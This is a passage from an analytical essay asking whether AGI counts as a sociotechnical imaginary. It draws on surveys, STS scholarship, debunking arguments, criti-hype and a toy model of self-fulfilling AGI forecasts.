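In January 2025, Masayoshi Son, head of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, told President Trump at the White House that AGI was coming "very, very soon". Son was there with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Larry Ellison of Oracle to announce Stargate, a data center project. A president who wants national dominance, a company that sells computing and a laboratory that wants to build AGI can all support such a project without agreeing on what AGI is.

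STS scholars call something that works this way a boundary object. Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer introduced the term in a 1989 study of a natural history museum at Berkeley. Trappers, amateur collectors and professional biologists worked with the same specimens for different reasons. They didn't need to agree on why a specimen mattered, as long as they agreed on how to label and preserve it.

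Nothing fixes the meaning of "AGI" the way a label identifies a specimen, so people may not notice when they mean different things by it. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Eryk Salvaggio, Margaret Mitchell and others, 2025) calls this an "illusion of consensus". The term is so familiar that people assume they share a goal and don't discuss what AI research is for.

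In an interview with Hendrix (2025), *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*, the AI ethics researcher Mitchell describes once working at an assistive technology company, where the aim was to help particular people and AGI was irrelevant. She thinks treating AGI as everyone's goal pushes such work aside. She may be right, but she doesn't offer evidence that assistive technology lost money or staff because of AGI.

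People can disagree about how to define AGI and still share a vision. *Unsocial Intelligence* first calls the assumptions behind AGI definitions "incompatible" but later says many of the differences are matters of emphasis. Jasanoff's definition of an imaginary also requires people to share a picture of social life, not a specification for a machine. Many South Korean officials and antinuclear activists shared such a picture even while they disagreed about reactors.

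People who want AGI broadly agree on what it would produce, but not on who would govern the society that received it. Altman and Dario Amodei both expect machines to do much of the world's research and, as a result, to reduce disease and poverty. Amodei wants a coalition of democracies to take the lead, while Chinese officials who promote AGI want it to serve modernization under the Communist Party. At least one OpenAI employee hopes to share the galaxy with artificial superintelligences.

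### The industry during Altman's dismissal

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and took him back within five days. In *How AI is imagined by industry during the Sam Altman controversy*, Stanusch and Rogers (2026) used the episode to study how people in and around the industry imagined AI. They collected about 1,900 posts from LinkedIn and 1,700 from X. They mapped how the posts and accounts were connected, then read a much smaller selection closely.

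They identified three imaginaries on LinkedIn. They use "longtermism" for talk of an approaching AGI that people must either align with human values or fear as a cause of extinction. In "techno-hagiography", people praised Altman as a lone genius who had returned in triumph. "Regulatory ambivalence" combined calls for rules with doubts that governments could write them, and some of these posts concluded that the industry should govern itself.

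Stanusch and Rogers argue that the industry uses these imaginaries to deal with criticism. Its members can turn the conversation to a dramatic future, which makes present harms seem minor. They can also admit a problem and present themselves as best able to solve it. On X, however, many people rejected both responses. They demanded urgent government regulation and criticized the dominance of white men in the industry. Stanusch and Rogers conclude that the industry's monopoly over the future "is not (yet) complete".

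The contrast between the two sites may partly reflect how the researchers found the posts. They searched LinkedIn for Altman's name, while on X they followed people from organizations that came up in web searches for six phrases, including "AI justice", "AI ethics" and "AI harms". Those phrases would lead to many critics on any site.

Two of the three imaginaries on LinkedIn also fit Jasanoff's definition poorly. Admiring Altman doesn't require any view of how people should live, and distrust of regulators is an opinion about policy. Only the talk of AGI described a transformed future, and much of that was about extinction. Some people on LinkedIn used the controversy to advertise courses or their own skills, so people can help perform a vision without caring much about it.

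Still, the study is evidence against a single vision of AGI. Even among people who work on AI or comment on it professionally, all reacting to the same controversy, some looked forward to AGI, some feared it and others thought it was a distraction.

### What the public expects and wants

Surveys from 2026 suggest that AI company staff and the public have very different expectations for the future. Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (2026) compares the company's staff with American adults, both polled in August. Among the staff who responded, 91 percent expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of the public. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do, so the gap isn't just because the public is poorly informed about current systems.

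At 91 percent, the expectation is about as widely shared as any belief in a large organization. But people who expect great things from AI are more likely to take a job at Anthropic and perhaps more likely to answer its survey. Among the public, 39 percent is still roughly 100 million adults, far more than the small circle that believed in AGI in the early 2000s.

The question was also about a discovery rather than a society. Someone could expect AI to win a Nobel Prize and still think that daily life will go on much as before, or that a few companies will take all the benefits. The survey therefore shows that many people share an expectation, but not that they share an imaginary, even at Anthropic.

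People can also expect something without wanting it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, a poll published in October 2026 by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, found that 64 percent of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties. Only 8 percent said that AI was developing too slowly.

A public preference for slower AI development counts against the claim that Americans share the vision in Altman's 2024 essay, in which the main obstacle was a shortage of chips and energy. But people can want the future he describes and still think AI is developing too fast. Amodei, for example, now wants slower development and hasn't given up his hopes for AI. To find out whether the public shares either man's vision, a pollster would have to ask people whether they want to live in the society he describes.

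Jasanoff's definition requires only that the people who hold a vision desire it, and AGI meets this condition among its promoters. The surveys help show how widely the vision is held, and they give no reason to think that most Americans hold it.

### Performance and technology

AGI easily meets two other conditions. Its promoters perform the vision in essays, interviews and White House announcements, and the US government now has children exploring "super intelligence" in a competition. These performances are public even when audiences are skeptical.

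The future that AGI's promoters describe is also "attainable through, and supportive of," science and technology. They go further than Vannevar Bush did in 1945, because they expect the technology to do the science itself, including the research that produces better AI.

### Contracts, budgets and official bodies

A vision is institutionally stabilized when it no longer depends on its first promoters. The two essays Barkett studied can't show that this has happened, so *The Compulsory Imaginary* calls the vision in them an "imaginary-in-formation".

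Evidence of how readers received the essays would help, but institutions can stabilize a vision that most people never accept. Black miners in southern Africa, for example, lived in the compounds of Cecil Rhodes's empire whether or not they believed in it. The institutions are therefore worth examining directly.

The AI companies provide the strongest evidence, because their vision of AGI no longer depends on any one founder. OpenAI's charter commits it to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and the commitment remained in place after three of its early promoters, Elon Musk, Amodei and Ilya Sutskever, left. Each later started another company that builds very advanced AI.

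Contracts and budgets are weaker evidence that AGI fits the definition. Microsoft and OpenAI gave AGI legal force in their contract for several years, then removed it in a renegotiation, which suggests that this part of the vision was never firmly established. The contracts for computing power will last much longer, but demand from paying customers could justify many of them without AGI.

Governments have done less about AGI than their language suggests. The two bodies that most clearly reflect the idea of AGI, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence and the Pentagon's steering committee, account for a small part of what governments spend on AI. A future Congress could abolish the committee with little disruption, whereas South Korea would find it much harder to abandon its nuclear reactors.

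### An industry's imaginary

Barkett calls Altman's and Amodei's essays examples of both a vanguard vision and an imaginary. The two differ in how widely people have accepted the vision, so which term fits depends on whose acceptance we consider.

Within the AI industry, AGI is an imaginary. Thousands of people in competing companies work toward it, and many of them want it. The companies have built it into their missions and research plans, and they promote it in public. The Harvard STS Program includes technology companies such as IBM and Apple among the institutions that can have imaginaries. The weakest part of this argument is that people in the industry disagree about who should govern the world after AGI.

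For the United States as a whole, "vanguard vision" is the better term. Most Americans don't expect what Anthropic's staff expect, and most think AI is moving too fast. Some officials have adopted the vision, but Congress declined to fund a crash program to build AGI. China and Europe are harder to judge because neither survey covered them.

AGI could remain a vision with technical and political support for a long time without becoming a national imaginary. Hendriks and colleagues describe a Swedish study of technologies for removing carbon dioxide from the atmosphere. Experts and some policymakers strongly backed these technologies, but the vision never caught on in wider society.

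### Problems with the concept

AGI is hard to classify partly because scholars have used the concept of a sociotechnical imaginary so often and so loosely that calling something one may convey little about it.

Hendriks and colleagues found that, by December 2021, 1,823 publications had cited the founding works of 2009 and 2015. They set aside books, theses and work in other languages, then used titles, abstracts and keywords to narrow the list to 612 articles. They excluded half of these, mainly for mentioning sociotechnical imaginaries only in passing. The remaining 306 appeared in 150 journals, 105 of which had published only one.

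This wide spread shows that researchers in many fields find the concept useful, but many of them may have little contact with the scholars who debate its meaning. The Harvard STS Program warns that concepts "cannot be applied indiscriminately, or else they lose their meaning". The review covers nothing after 2021, so it doesn't show whether researchers studying AGI have applied the concept more carefully.

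The literature is also biased toward the present. Fewer than ten of the 306 articles examined historical imaginaries, and Hendriks and colleagues found little work on how imaginaries lose their appeal. Researchers who mostly study visions at the height of their popularity may overestimate how stable those visions are. This mistake is especially easy to make with AGI, because it has been prominent for only a few years.

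Another criticism is that scholars assume the consensus they ought to demonstrate. In *Sociotechnical imaginaries and WPR* (2022), the political theorist Carol Bacchi asks which "collective" is supposed to be doing the imagining. She compares the concept of a sociotechnical imaginary with "political culture", a term she traces to the 1920s, when it made the United States seem united despite strikes and riots. A phrase like "the American sociotechnical imagination" could hide dissent in the same way.

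Carrigan suspects that the reasoning is circular. Jasanoff says that a vision becomes an imaginary once a community adopts it, but she doesn't say how to distinguish this from many individuals coming to think alike. Scholars may then call a vision communal simply because it has spread, and explain its spread by its communal character. Carrigan also complains that scholars recognize competition between imaginaries but overlook disagreement within one. Such an analysis would miss, for example, the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier".

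Three researchers who reply on Bacchi's page, Svea Kiesewetter, Lina Rahm and Johanna Tangnäs, think the concept can be defended against these objections. They point out that Jasanoff's own account includes a phase of resistance, and they suggest reading "collectively imagined" as "often represented as". That reading would improve much of the writing on AGI. Barkett's evidence, for instance, supports the claim that two executives represent advanced AI as inevitable, but not that a society imagines it that way.

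The field has little evidence about ordinary people. Rudek examined 135 abstracts and found that researchers concentrated on political and other organized actors. He leaves open whether studying these actors is enough to support claims about what a society believes. He also notes that the 2015 definition doesn't explain how or why people come to hold a vision collectively. *Unboxing the imaginary*, an article on how people in high-tech development imagine the future, argues that the concept is often too broad for studying actual acts of imagining.

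Rudek describes a study in which Jessica Smith and Abraham Tidwell found that miners and others in mining areas imagined the future of energy differently from the consumers at the center of the dominant vision. Researchers could do a similar study of AGI by interviewing the electricians who build data centers or the office workers whose jobs AGI is supposed to take over.

### A study that could show AGI is not an imaginary

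Before testing whether AGI fits the definition of an imaginary, researchers would have to choose a group to study, such as American adults or the employees of AI companies, and say what result would count against the claim. Jasanoff's definition makes such a result easier to specify, because a vision that fails any one of its conditions is not an imaginary.

Researchers could start by asking a random sample of the group to describe an ordinary day in 2045. Some people would be asked to suppose that AI developers had succeeded in building "AGI", and others that they had succeeded in building machines that can do nearly all intellectual work. A third set would read a question that doesn't mention AI. Assistants who didn't know which version each person had read would then record who works, who governs and who owns the machines in each answer.

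If the answers about AGI were no more alike than the answers about 2045 in general, the group would have no shared vision of life with AGI. If they were alike only when people saw the term "AGI", this would be close to the "illusion of consensus", because people would be repeating familiar phrases they don't connect with the machines themselves.

The next step would be to ask people to choose between the society they had described and one with very useful AI but no AGI. If most of the group preferred the society without AGI, then AGI would not be their desirable future, even if they firmly expected it to arrive.

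Claims about institutions would need a different kind of evidence. Researchers could follow the Pentagon's committee through a change of government, or an AI company through the loss of its founder, and see whether work on AGI continued. They could also look for drafts and internal calculations that show what officials or executives would have done without the idea of AGI. If their budgets and plans would have been the same, the idea did not shape them.

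The guidance on methods from Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society suggests two additions. Controversies are a good source of information about people with little power, so the researchers could interview residents on both sides of a dispute over a data center. Comparisons across countries or periods can show whether a commitment lasts. A survey repeated after several disappointing years for AI would be a much better test of stability than one conducted during a boom.

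Finally, the researchers should test their own method. They could give experienced analysts two sets of company documents and speeches, one about AGI and one about a less glamorous technology, such as industrial refrigeration. The analysts would apply the same definition to both and record which conditions each technology met. Refrigeration companies also promise a better future, with safer food and medicines that survive long journeys. If the analysts found an imaginary there just as readily, we would learn very little from their finding about AGI.

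## Whether calling AGI an imaginary explains it or dismisses it

A careful study might find that people at AI companies share an imaginary of AGI. That would tell us what future they want and which institutions are helping to bring it about, but not whether they have good reason to expect AGI. Some critics of AGI write as if it showed that people at these companies have no good reason, since company interests and science fiction are enough to explain their belief. That conclusion needs a further premise, which is hard to establish.

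### From causes to doubt

The skeptic's argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Interests, institutions and stories cause people to believe that AGI is coming.
2. Beliefs with these causes don't track the truth.
3. So people who believe that AGI is coming have no good reason to.

Philosophers call this a debunking argument. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives its general form while discussing moral beliefs that evolution may have shaped. The first premise is that a belief has a particular cause, and the second is that this cause is "off track", meaning it is unconnected to whether the belief is true. For example, someone who discovers that they formed a belief by flipping a coin should stop relying on it.

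A critic who leaves out the second premise commits the genetic fallacy, which is rejecting a claim because of where it came from. Kahane's example is Karl Marx, who may have had a painful skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing. Someone suggested that the disease explains his theory of alienation. Even if it does, a critic still has to find something wrong with Marx's reasons. True beliefs also have causes, so if Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics or come to believe in relativity, but that is no objection to relativity.

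A belief's causes undermine it only if they leave no room for anything that would have led the person toward the truth, which makes the first premise hard to establish. Interests clearly play some part in belief in AGI, as with the executive who wanted it always to be six months to a year away to help recruitment. But believers have also watched AI models improve, and that evidence should affect a forecast. A debunker would have to show that they would believe just as firmly if the models had stopped improving years ago. Kahane calls the historical explanations that Friedrich Nietzsche and Peter Singer gave for moral beliefs "at best sketchy speculations", and many explanations of belief in AGI are no better supported.

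The second premise needs evidence of its own, because a process can serve some other purpose and still track the truth. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* describes how debunkers contrast moral beliefs with perception. Natural selection favored eyesight because it helped our ancestors survive, but it helped them by being mostly accurate. Interests can also favor accurate beliefs. An investor who plans to hold shares in an AI company for 20 years wants to know whether its technology will work, while one who plans to sell them next month mainly needs to know what other investors will believe.

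Interests, institutions and stories differ in how reliably they lead people to true beliefs. A laboratory that publishes its failures is a better guide to the truth than one that publishes only its successes, and a novel about robots is hardly a guide at all. Since nearly all beliefs about the future come from such sources, anyone who wants to debunk belief in AGI by pointing to its origins has to examine the particular sources involved.

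Probability gives a way to measure how far off track a source is. Suppose you think there is a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2030, which is odds of 1 to 4, and then the head of an AI company predicts it. You should multiply your odds by this ratio:

chance of the prediction if AGI is coming ÷ chance of the prediction if it isn't.

If executives would make the prediction 90 percent of the time whether or not AGI was coming, the ratio is 1, and your estimate should stay at 20 percent. If they would make it 90 percent of the time when AGI was coming and 60 percent of the time when it wasn't, the ratio is 1.5. Your odds rise from 0.25 to 0.375, a probability of about 27 percent.

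These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how little a successful debunking argument proves. If the executive's prediction is worthless as evidence, your estimate stays where it was. As Kahane puts it, debunking can show that someone isn't justified in believing something, but not that the belief is false.

Debunking can also apply to both sides of a dispute. According to Shane Legg, researchers who talked about AGI in the early 2000s risked their reputations. That pressure would have discouraged them from believing in AGI whether or not it was possible. If social pressure discredits belief in AGI today, it also discredits some of the earlier disbelief.

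### Bloor's symmetry principle

Sociologists of science have long faced this problem. In the 1970s David Bloor, a philosopher and sociologist at the University of Edinburgh, developed an approach to scientific knowledge he called the Strong Programme. *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"* summarizes the four rules in his 1976 book *Knowledge and Social Imagery*. Sociologists should look for the causes of beliefs, and they should be impartial, explaining true beliefs as well as false ones. They should use the same types of cause for both, which is the symmetry principle. They should also be willing to apply the method to sociology itself.

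Under Bloor's third rule, true and false beliefs both have social causes, so finding such causes doesn't show whether a belief is true. A scholar can therefore explain why people at OpenAI expect AGI without saying whether they are right. Without the rule, scholars may be tempted to explain true beliefs by evidence and false ones by social causes, which makes a social explanation sound like an accusation of error.

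Philosophers often accused Bloor of treating all beliefs as equally valid. When Briatte asked about this charge in *Interview with David Bloor* (2007), Bloor answered that his critics had made it up. He wanted "equal curiosity" about true and false beliefs, and pointed out that this principle makes sense only if beliefs can be divided into true and false.

Some scientists thought Bloor was denying that evidence influences researchers. He called this a completely indefensible reading, and his 1976 book said that other causes work alongside social ones. An explanation of belief in AGI that followed his rules would therefore include the performance of AI models as well as money and stories. Evidence can also help cause a false belief, as when a chatbot's fluent answer convinces someone that the chatbot has checked the facts.

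Bloor contrasted his approach with that of the sociologist Harry Collins, who recommends studying science as if it were seeing pictures in a fire, where the pictures come mostly from the person looking. Forecasters of AGI look at models that already exist, even though most people think nobody has built AGI yet. A scholar who used Collins's approach and ignored those models couldn't tell whether a company had changed its forecast because of a test result or because of a new investor.

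### When "imaginary" comes to mean "unreal"

An imaginary in the STS sense can concern something real, such as a working nuclear reactor, but writers on AGI sometimes slip from that sense into the everyday one, in which "imaginary" means "not real".

Cybernetic Forests' *Artificial General Imaginaries* describes workshops the writer has taken part in, where people design technology to solve a particular problem. According to the essay, somebody suggests using AGI every time, and soon the group is debating machine consciousness instead of the problem. The essay calls AGI a "thought-terminating cliché" because people can always say it will take care of the difficult politics later. This is one person's experience, but it could be accurate even if AGI arrived next year.

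The same essay says that designers should cultivate "techno-social imaginaries", which can empower people. Here an imaginary is a shared vision and a good thing to have. Later the essay calls AGI "that imaginary tech", where the word means "not real". The essay gives reasons for skepticism, including that the known paths to AGI are unproven, but the fact that AGI is a shared vision isn't one of them.

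O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, does something similar in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*. He thinks the companies building AI use talk of superintelligence to gain power. He describes projects he admires under the heading "Alternative Imaginaries for the Age of AI", but he uses "imaginary" to mean unreal when he writes of superintelligence as "non-existent AGI" and "imaginary future minds".

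Critics have complained about this kind of ambiguity in the AI industry's own language. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) uses the term "glosslighting" for language that makes AI sound human, and argues that it helps produce the misunderstandings that hype depends on. An engineer can say that a model "learns" and mean only that a program adjusts some numbers, while the public pictures a student. "Imaginary" can mislead in the same way. Readers take it to mean that AGI is a fantasy, and a critic who is challenged can reply that it only meant a shared vision. Critics may well do this out of carelessness, not strategy, but it has the same effect on readers.

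Two of the main papers on AGI handle the distinction very differently. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett writes that "the point is not that Altman and Amodei are wrong", but that their visions can't replace a wider public debate. Barkett deliberately asks which institutions would let outsiders contest their projections instead of whether the projections are accurate, so the paper would need little revision if AGI arrived in 2030 and cured most diseases.

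Barkett isn't neutral about everything, though, and criticizes both executives for presenting particular people's choices as historical necessity. That criticism is correct only if people could have chosen differently. If competition between companies and states made AGI almost impossible to stop, "inevitable" would be a fairly accurate description. Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model suggests that companies can at least choose their speed, but close reading could not have provided this evidence about the world.

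Belsunces Gonçalves begins by assuming an answer to a question that Barkett sets aside, whether AGI is feasible. The first paragraph of the paper on deep hype describes AGI as "lacking clear definition or technical feasibility". The introduction then says only that researchers disagree about its feasibility. Some of the researchers cited think today's methods can't produce AGI, while others, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, argued in 2023 that language models already are a form of it. Later, the paper calls AGI a fiction because it isn't feasible, but the conclusion again describes its feasibility as disputed.

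The difference between explaining AGI and dismissing it matters because Belsunces Gonçalves defines deep hype as a kind of overpromising, and nobody can tell whether a promise is excessive without estimating what the technology will do. If AGI turned out to be feasible, the account of how vague promises attract investors would still hold, but the claim that they are investing in something infeasible would be false.

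### Two worlds that look the same in 2026

Two worlds could be identical in December 2026 in every respect that a scholar of imaginaries would study. Executives have written the same essays, companies have signed the same contracts, and the public has given pollsters the same answers. Developers in one world then build AGI in 2030, while an unforeseen technical obstacle in the other prevents anyone from ever building it.

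A study of AGI as an imaginary in 2026 would be equally true whether or not AGI arrived in 2030. If AGI was the AI industry's imaginary but not the nation's, its later arrival would not change that. Historians in 2040 would tell the story differently, but they would have no reason to correct the study's account of what people believed and did in 2026.

The two worlds probably can't be quite so similar, because the models in the first must already have some property that leads to AGI. But that difference would be in the models, which forecasters test, and not in the essays and contracts.

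The best policy, however, differs between the two worlds. Suppose a government can afford only one of two programs. The first would prepare for AGI, with plans for mass unemployment and the power to halt dangerous training. The second would protect workers from the AI that employers already use, such as the software O'Sullivan describes that times warehouse workers' movements. The table gives each program an invented value.

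| Program | If AGI arrives in 2030 | If AGI never arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare for AGI | 10 | 0 |
| Protect workers from today's AI | 2 | 2 |

If p is the probability that AGI arrives in 2030, preparing for it has an expected value of 10p, which is more than the 2 from protecting workers whenever p is above 20 percent. An official who thinks the chance is 5 percent should protect workers, and one who thinks it is 50 percent should prepare for AGI. The official needs a forecast to choose between the programs, and a study of the imaginary doesn't supply one.

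Calling AGI an imaginary can still improve the decision, because people chose the options and the values. Officials who rely on AI companies for their picture of the future may never ask warehouse workers what protection is worth to them. If the workers' answer raised the value of protection from 2 to 6, the government should prepare for AGI only if the chance of AGI was above 60 percent.

A study might also reveal an option that both sides had overlooked. Independent inspectors with access to any company's AI would be useful whether or not AGI arrives, because they could examine warehouse software as well as a new frontier model. If that program were worth 4 in both cases, it would beat the original plan to protect workers, and it would beat preparing for AGI unless the chance of AGI was above 40 percent. Policies that work in both cases make the forecast less important, but rarely irrelevant.

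A forecast isn't enough either. Someone who knew for certain that AGI would arrive in 2030 still wouldn't know who ought to own it or whether people should try to stop it.

### Whether it is neutral to leave accuracy out

Scholars who set aside whether claims about AGI are accurate can still affect politics through what they leave out, even if they think they are being neutral. If a scholar described the hopes and interests behind a vaccination campaign but never mentioned that the vaccine worked, many readers would come away doubting the vaccine. Similarly, an official who reads only about the rhetoric of AGI may conclude that there is nothing to prepare for, which would be a serious mistake if AGI arrived in 2030.

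O'Sullivan gives the usual STS reply that the real political question is who decides what kinds of intelligence people build. He wants workers to have a say in the software that manages them and citizens' assemblies to have real authority over whether a city uses facial recognition. He writes that none of this depends on whether AGI arrives, and adds that citizens can debate transport policy without understanding how engines burn fuel.

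O'Sullivan is right that people deserve a say in both worlds, but citizens who debate transport policy need a rough idea of how many cars there will be. He also argues that time spent on the dangers of AGI is time taken from people whom AI is already harming, such as content moderators who watch violent videos all day for low pay. Whether that should change our priorities depends partly on how likely AGI is. His warning against spending public money on a single speculative future is sounder, because it applies even if nobody can make a good forecast. However, it would also justify spending some of the money on preparing for AGI.

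Barkett recognizes part of the difficulty. Public debate about a technology usually assumes that people can find out what they would gain and lose from it, but even the developers of the most advanced AI are uncertain what their systems will be able to do. Forums designed for nuclear waste or genetics may therefore not work for AI. Barkett leaves the design of better forums to future research, but participants in any forum will have to discuss forecasts.

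In *Why Has Critique Run out of Steam?*, Latour (2004), one of the founders of STS, worries about how his field's methods are used outside the university. He quotes the strategist Frank Luntz, who saw that the scientific debate on global warming was closing against American Republicans and advised them to keep making "the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue". Latour had spent years showing how much uncertainty and negotiation go into establishing a scientific fact. He had hoped to free the public from facts that experts had declared settled too early, but now sees people using similar arguments against facts that could save lives. He asks whether he was wrong to help invent the field.

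Climate scientists had strong evidence that people were warming the planet, whereas AI researchers still disagree about when AGI will arrive and even what it is. So doubting a forecast of AGI by 2030 isn't like denying global warming. But Latour also criticizes a habit of argument, which critics can have whether or not the belief they attack is well supported.

In Latour's account, critics treat the things they don't believe in as empty screens onto which other people project their wishes, which he calls the fairy position. They then explain those people's behavior by forces they do believe in, such as class or economic interest, and treat these forces as facts that need no examination. He calls this the fact position. Critics can always win because they never ask whether the forces they rely on are projections too, or whether the object they dismiss might have some effect of its own.

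O'Sullivan's essay largely fits this pattern. He treats superintelligence as a prophecy that serves the powerful, and profit as the reality behind it. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, employees threatened to leave and Microsoft offered to hire them. O'Sullivan concludes that "it was never about saving humanity; it was about profit". Profit surely mattered a great deal, but a desire for it doesn't easily explain why board members gave up their seats in a dispute over Altman's candor. Some of the employees may also have sincerely believed in both Altman and the mission.

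Latour was also troubled by how much careless social criticism resembles conspiracy theories. In both, someone disbelieves what people say and then reveals powerful hidden forces. Will Douglas Heaven compared belief in AGI to a conspiracy theory, but some explanations of that belief resemble one at least as much.

Latour wanted his colleagues to keep studying how people make facts, but to get closer to the facts by treating them as "matters of concern", issues that bring together many people and things. His example is the space shuttle Columbia, which most people took for granted until it broke apart in 2003 and investigators had to collect the pieces. A study of AGI in this spirit would examine the evaluators, chips and test results as closely as the speeches.

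### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, thinks critics often help the companies they attack. In a 2021 essay he coined the word "criti-hype". *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on American regulation of AI, explains it as criticism that both depends on the hype around a technology and adds to it. A critic who accepts a sales pitch and warns of terrible consequences still spreads the pitch's claims.

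The paper's example is software that is supposed to detect people's emotions. Early drafts of the EU's AI Act focused on the danger that the software could manipulate emotions on a mass scale, which assumed that it worked extremely well. The paper argues that rules based on such dramatic fears would leave out more ordinary harms, such as employers using the software to choose whom to hire. Campaigners for a ban helped shift the Act's focus to the harms the software actually causes.

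Vinsel's idea soon reached the debate about AGI. Vice's podcast *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, with Vinsel as a guest, applies it to warnings that AGI might fire nuclear missiles or turn everyone into paperclips. But the criticism depends on a judgment about accuracy. The paper on regulation calls a warning criti-hype on the grounds that the technology doesn't work as people say. If AGI really could escape human control, a warning about it would be no more criti-hype than a warning about a hurricane. A scholar who has set aside the question of accuracy therefore can't consistently use the term against people who warn about AGI.

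Vinsel has since made a related criticism of his own colleagues. According to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, he complained in 2024 that academics who denounce the harms of technology often go on to study the most hyped new invention, even if hardly anyone uses it yet. The same complaint could easily be made of scholars who write about AGI as an imaginary. They can reply that the contracts, laws and data centers already exist, whatever happens to AGI. This is a good defense of a study of Anthropic's computing contracts, but a weaker defense of another close reading of Altman's essays.

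### The critics' own futures

Bloor's principle also applies to people who reject the vision of AGI. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue that AI will change the world as electricity did, over decades, because organizations are slow to adopt new methods. They also argue that people will stay in control and that existing institutions can adapt. They call this a vision, and present it as a description of AI today, a prediction, and advice on how to treat it. A researcher could ask the same questions about this vision as about Altman's, including who finds it appealing and which institutions act on it.

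The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) is even more explicit about wanting a different future, and Oldenburg and Papyshev quote its statement that it "dare[s] to imagine better futures". They call DAIR determinist, as they do MIRI, because it expects AI to deepen inequality unless people reorganize how they do research. That label is as doubtful here as it was for MIRI, because the outcome DAIR expects depends on what people do. But Oldenburg and Papyshev are right to analyze DAIR's future in the same terms as Marc Andreessen's.

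It is less certain whether these visions are full imaginaries. DAIR's program is a vanguard vision by the same standard that makes AGI one in the United States, since few people outside DAIR's field have adopted the program. But critics do have some institutional support. Oldenburg and Papyshev say that critical scholarship on AI has informed the EU's AI Act. O'Sullivan's alternatives include established organizations such as the First Nations Information Governance Centre in Canada, which insists that projects using Indigenous people's data be accountable to their communities.

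The critics' beliefs also have social causes. Kahane discusses Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that could give people any pleasant experience they liked. Most philosophers think it would be a mistake to plug in for life, and take this as proof that pleasure isn't all that matters. But many undergraduates aren't convinced, and perhaps few of them become philosophers, so the agreement among professors may partly reflect who stayed in the field.

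Self-selection could affect opinion on both sides of the argument about AGI. People who think AGI is nonsense probably don't apply to Anthropic, and people who find it thrilling may not choose a career in critical studies of technology. Each group would then hear its own opinion from nearly every colleague. A writer or professor whose work AGI might replace also has a reason to hope that it isn't coming, though neither this nor self-selection shows that the critics are wrong.

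If every position in the debate is an imaginary or part of one, the label can't count against one position more than another. Kahane makes a parallel point about philosophers who use evolution to debunk their opponents' moral intuitions while relying on their own. If evolution undermines moral intuitions in general, it undermines theirs too. Likewise, a critic who thinks that interests, institutions and stories discredit any belief they help to cause would have to give up "AI as Normal Technology" along with AGI. By Bloor's last rule, the critic would also have to give up the sociology that led to this conclusion.

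Some visions of AGI can be better than others even if all of them are imaginaries, because each contains claims about the future that people can test against events. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption, while Altman expects rapid change, so their forecasts can't both be right about the same ten years.

Each vision also contains a judgment about how people ought to live, and a debunking argument may have more force against that judgment. Kahane notes that learning where a belief came from matters most when someone has run out of further reasons for it, as often happens with beliefs about what is good. The argument assumes that there are truths about what is good, since otherwise a judgment has nothing to get wrong. If there are, executives who find it simply obvious that AI companies should lead humanity into the future ought to consider how much their jobs influenced that belief, as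 should professors who find it obvious that the companies ought to consult more professors.

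## Whether a correct forecast can be told from a self-fulfilling one

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast of AGI can change how likely the predicted event is. If investors believe the forecast, they pay for the chips and researchers that developers need. So if AGI arrives in 2030, the people who predicted it will have been correct, whether they saw it coming or helped to cause it. The two cases differ in whether AGI would have arrived even if hardly anyone had believed them.

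### A small model of belief and investment

This model is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate. Let b be the probability that people in general give to AGI by some date. Let I(b) be the investment that this belief attracts, and P(I) the chance that this investment delivers AGI in time. A belief is self-consistent when

b = P(I(b)).

In words, once people have invested according to their belief, the belief matches the true chance.

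Suppose that P is 0.6 however much people spend. The only self-consistent belief is then 0.6. People who believe 0.9 or 0.2 are wrong, but their beliefs don't change the odds. This could be roughly true of AGI across the range of budgets that companies are considering, though not at a budget of zero, because nobody could train a model without money.

Suppose instead that the chance P is 0.1 below a threshold of spending and 0.7 above it, and that people spend enough to pass the threshold whenever their shared estimate b is greater than 0.4. If everyone believes the chance is 0.7, they spend enough to make it 0.7. If everyone believes it is 0.1, they spend too little to raise it above 0.1. Both beliefs are therefore self-consistent. A belief of 0.5 is not, because it leads to enough spending to raise the chance to 0.7, and people who notice this will revise their estimate upward. Similarly,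 a belief of 0.3 leads to too little spending to pass the threshold, so the chance is 0.1 and people who notice this will revise their estimate downward.

With such a threshold, an expert whom everyone trusts can't just report the chance of AGI, because the chance depends on what the expert says. Either 0.7 or 0.1 would be accurate if the expert announced it, so choosing between them is partly a decision about whether people should try to build AGI.

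If P is 0.05 whatever people spend, but everyone believes it is 0.7, the result is a bubble. People invest as much money and build as many data centers as before, but the chance of AGI stays at 0.05.

An observer who knows that everyone believes 0.7, but not how P depends on spending, might consider the three possibilities equally likely. When the date comes, the observer can update by multiplying the probability of each possibility by the chance of the actual outcome under it, then rescaling so that the results add up to 100 percent. If AGI arrives, for example, the probability of the first possibility rises from one third to 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.7 + 0.05), or about 44 percent.

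| How P depends on spending | Beforehand | If AGI arrives | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 whatever people spend | 33% | 44% | 24% |
| 0.1 or 0.7, depending on a threshold | 33% | 52% | 18% |
| 0.05 whatever people spend | 33% | 4% | 58% |

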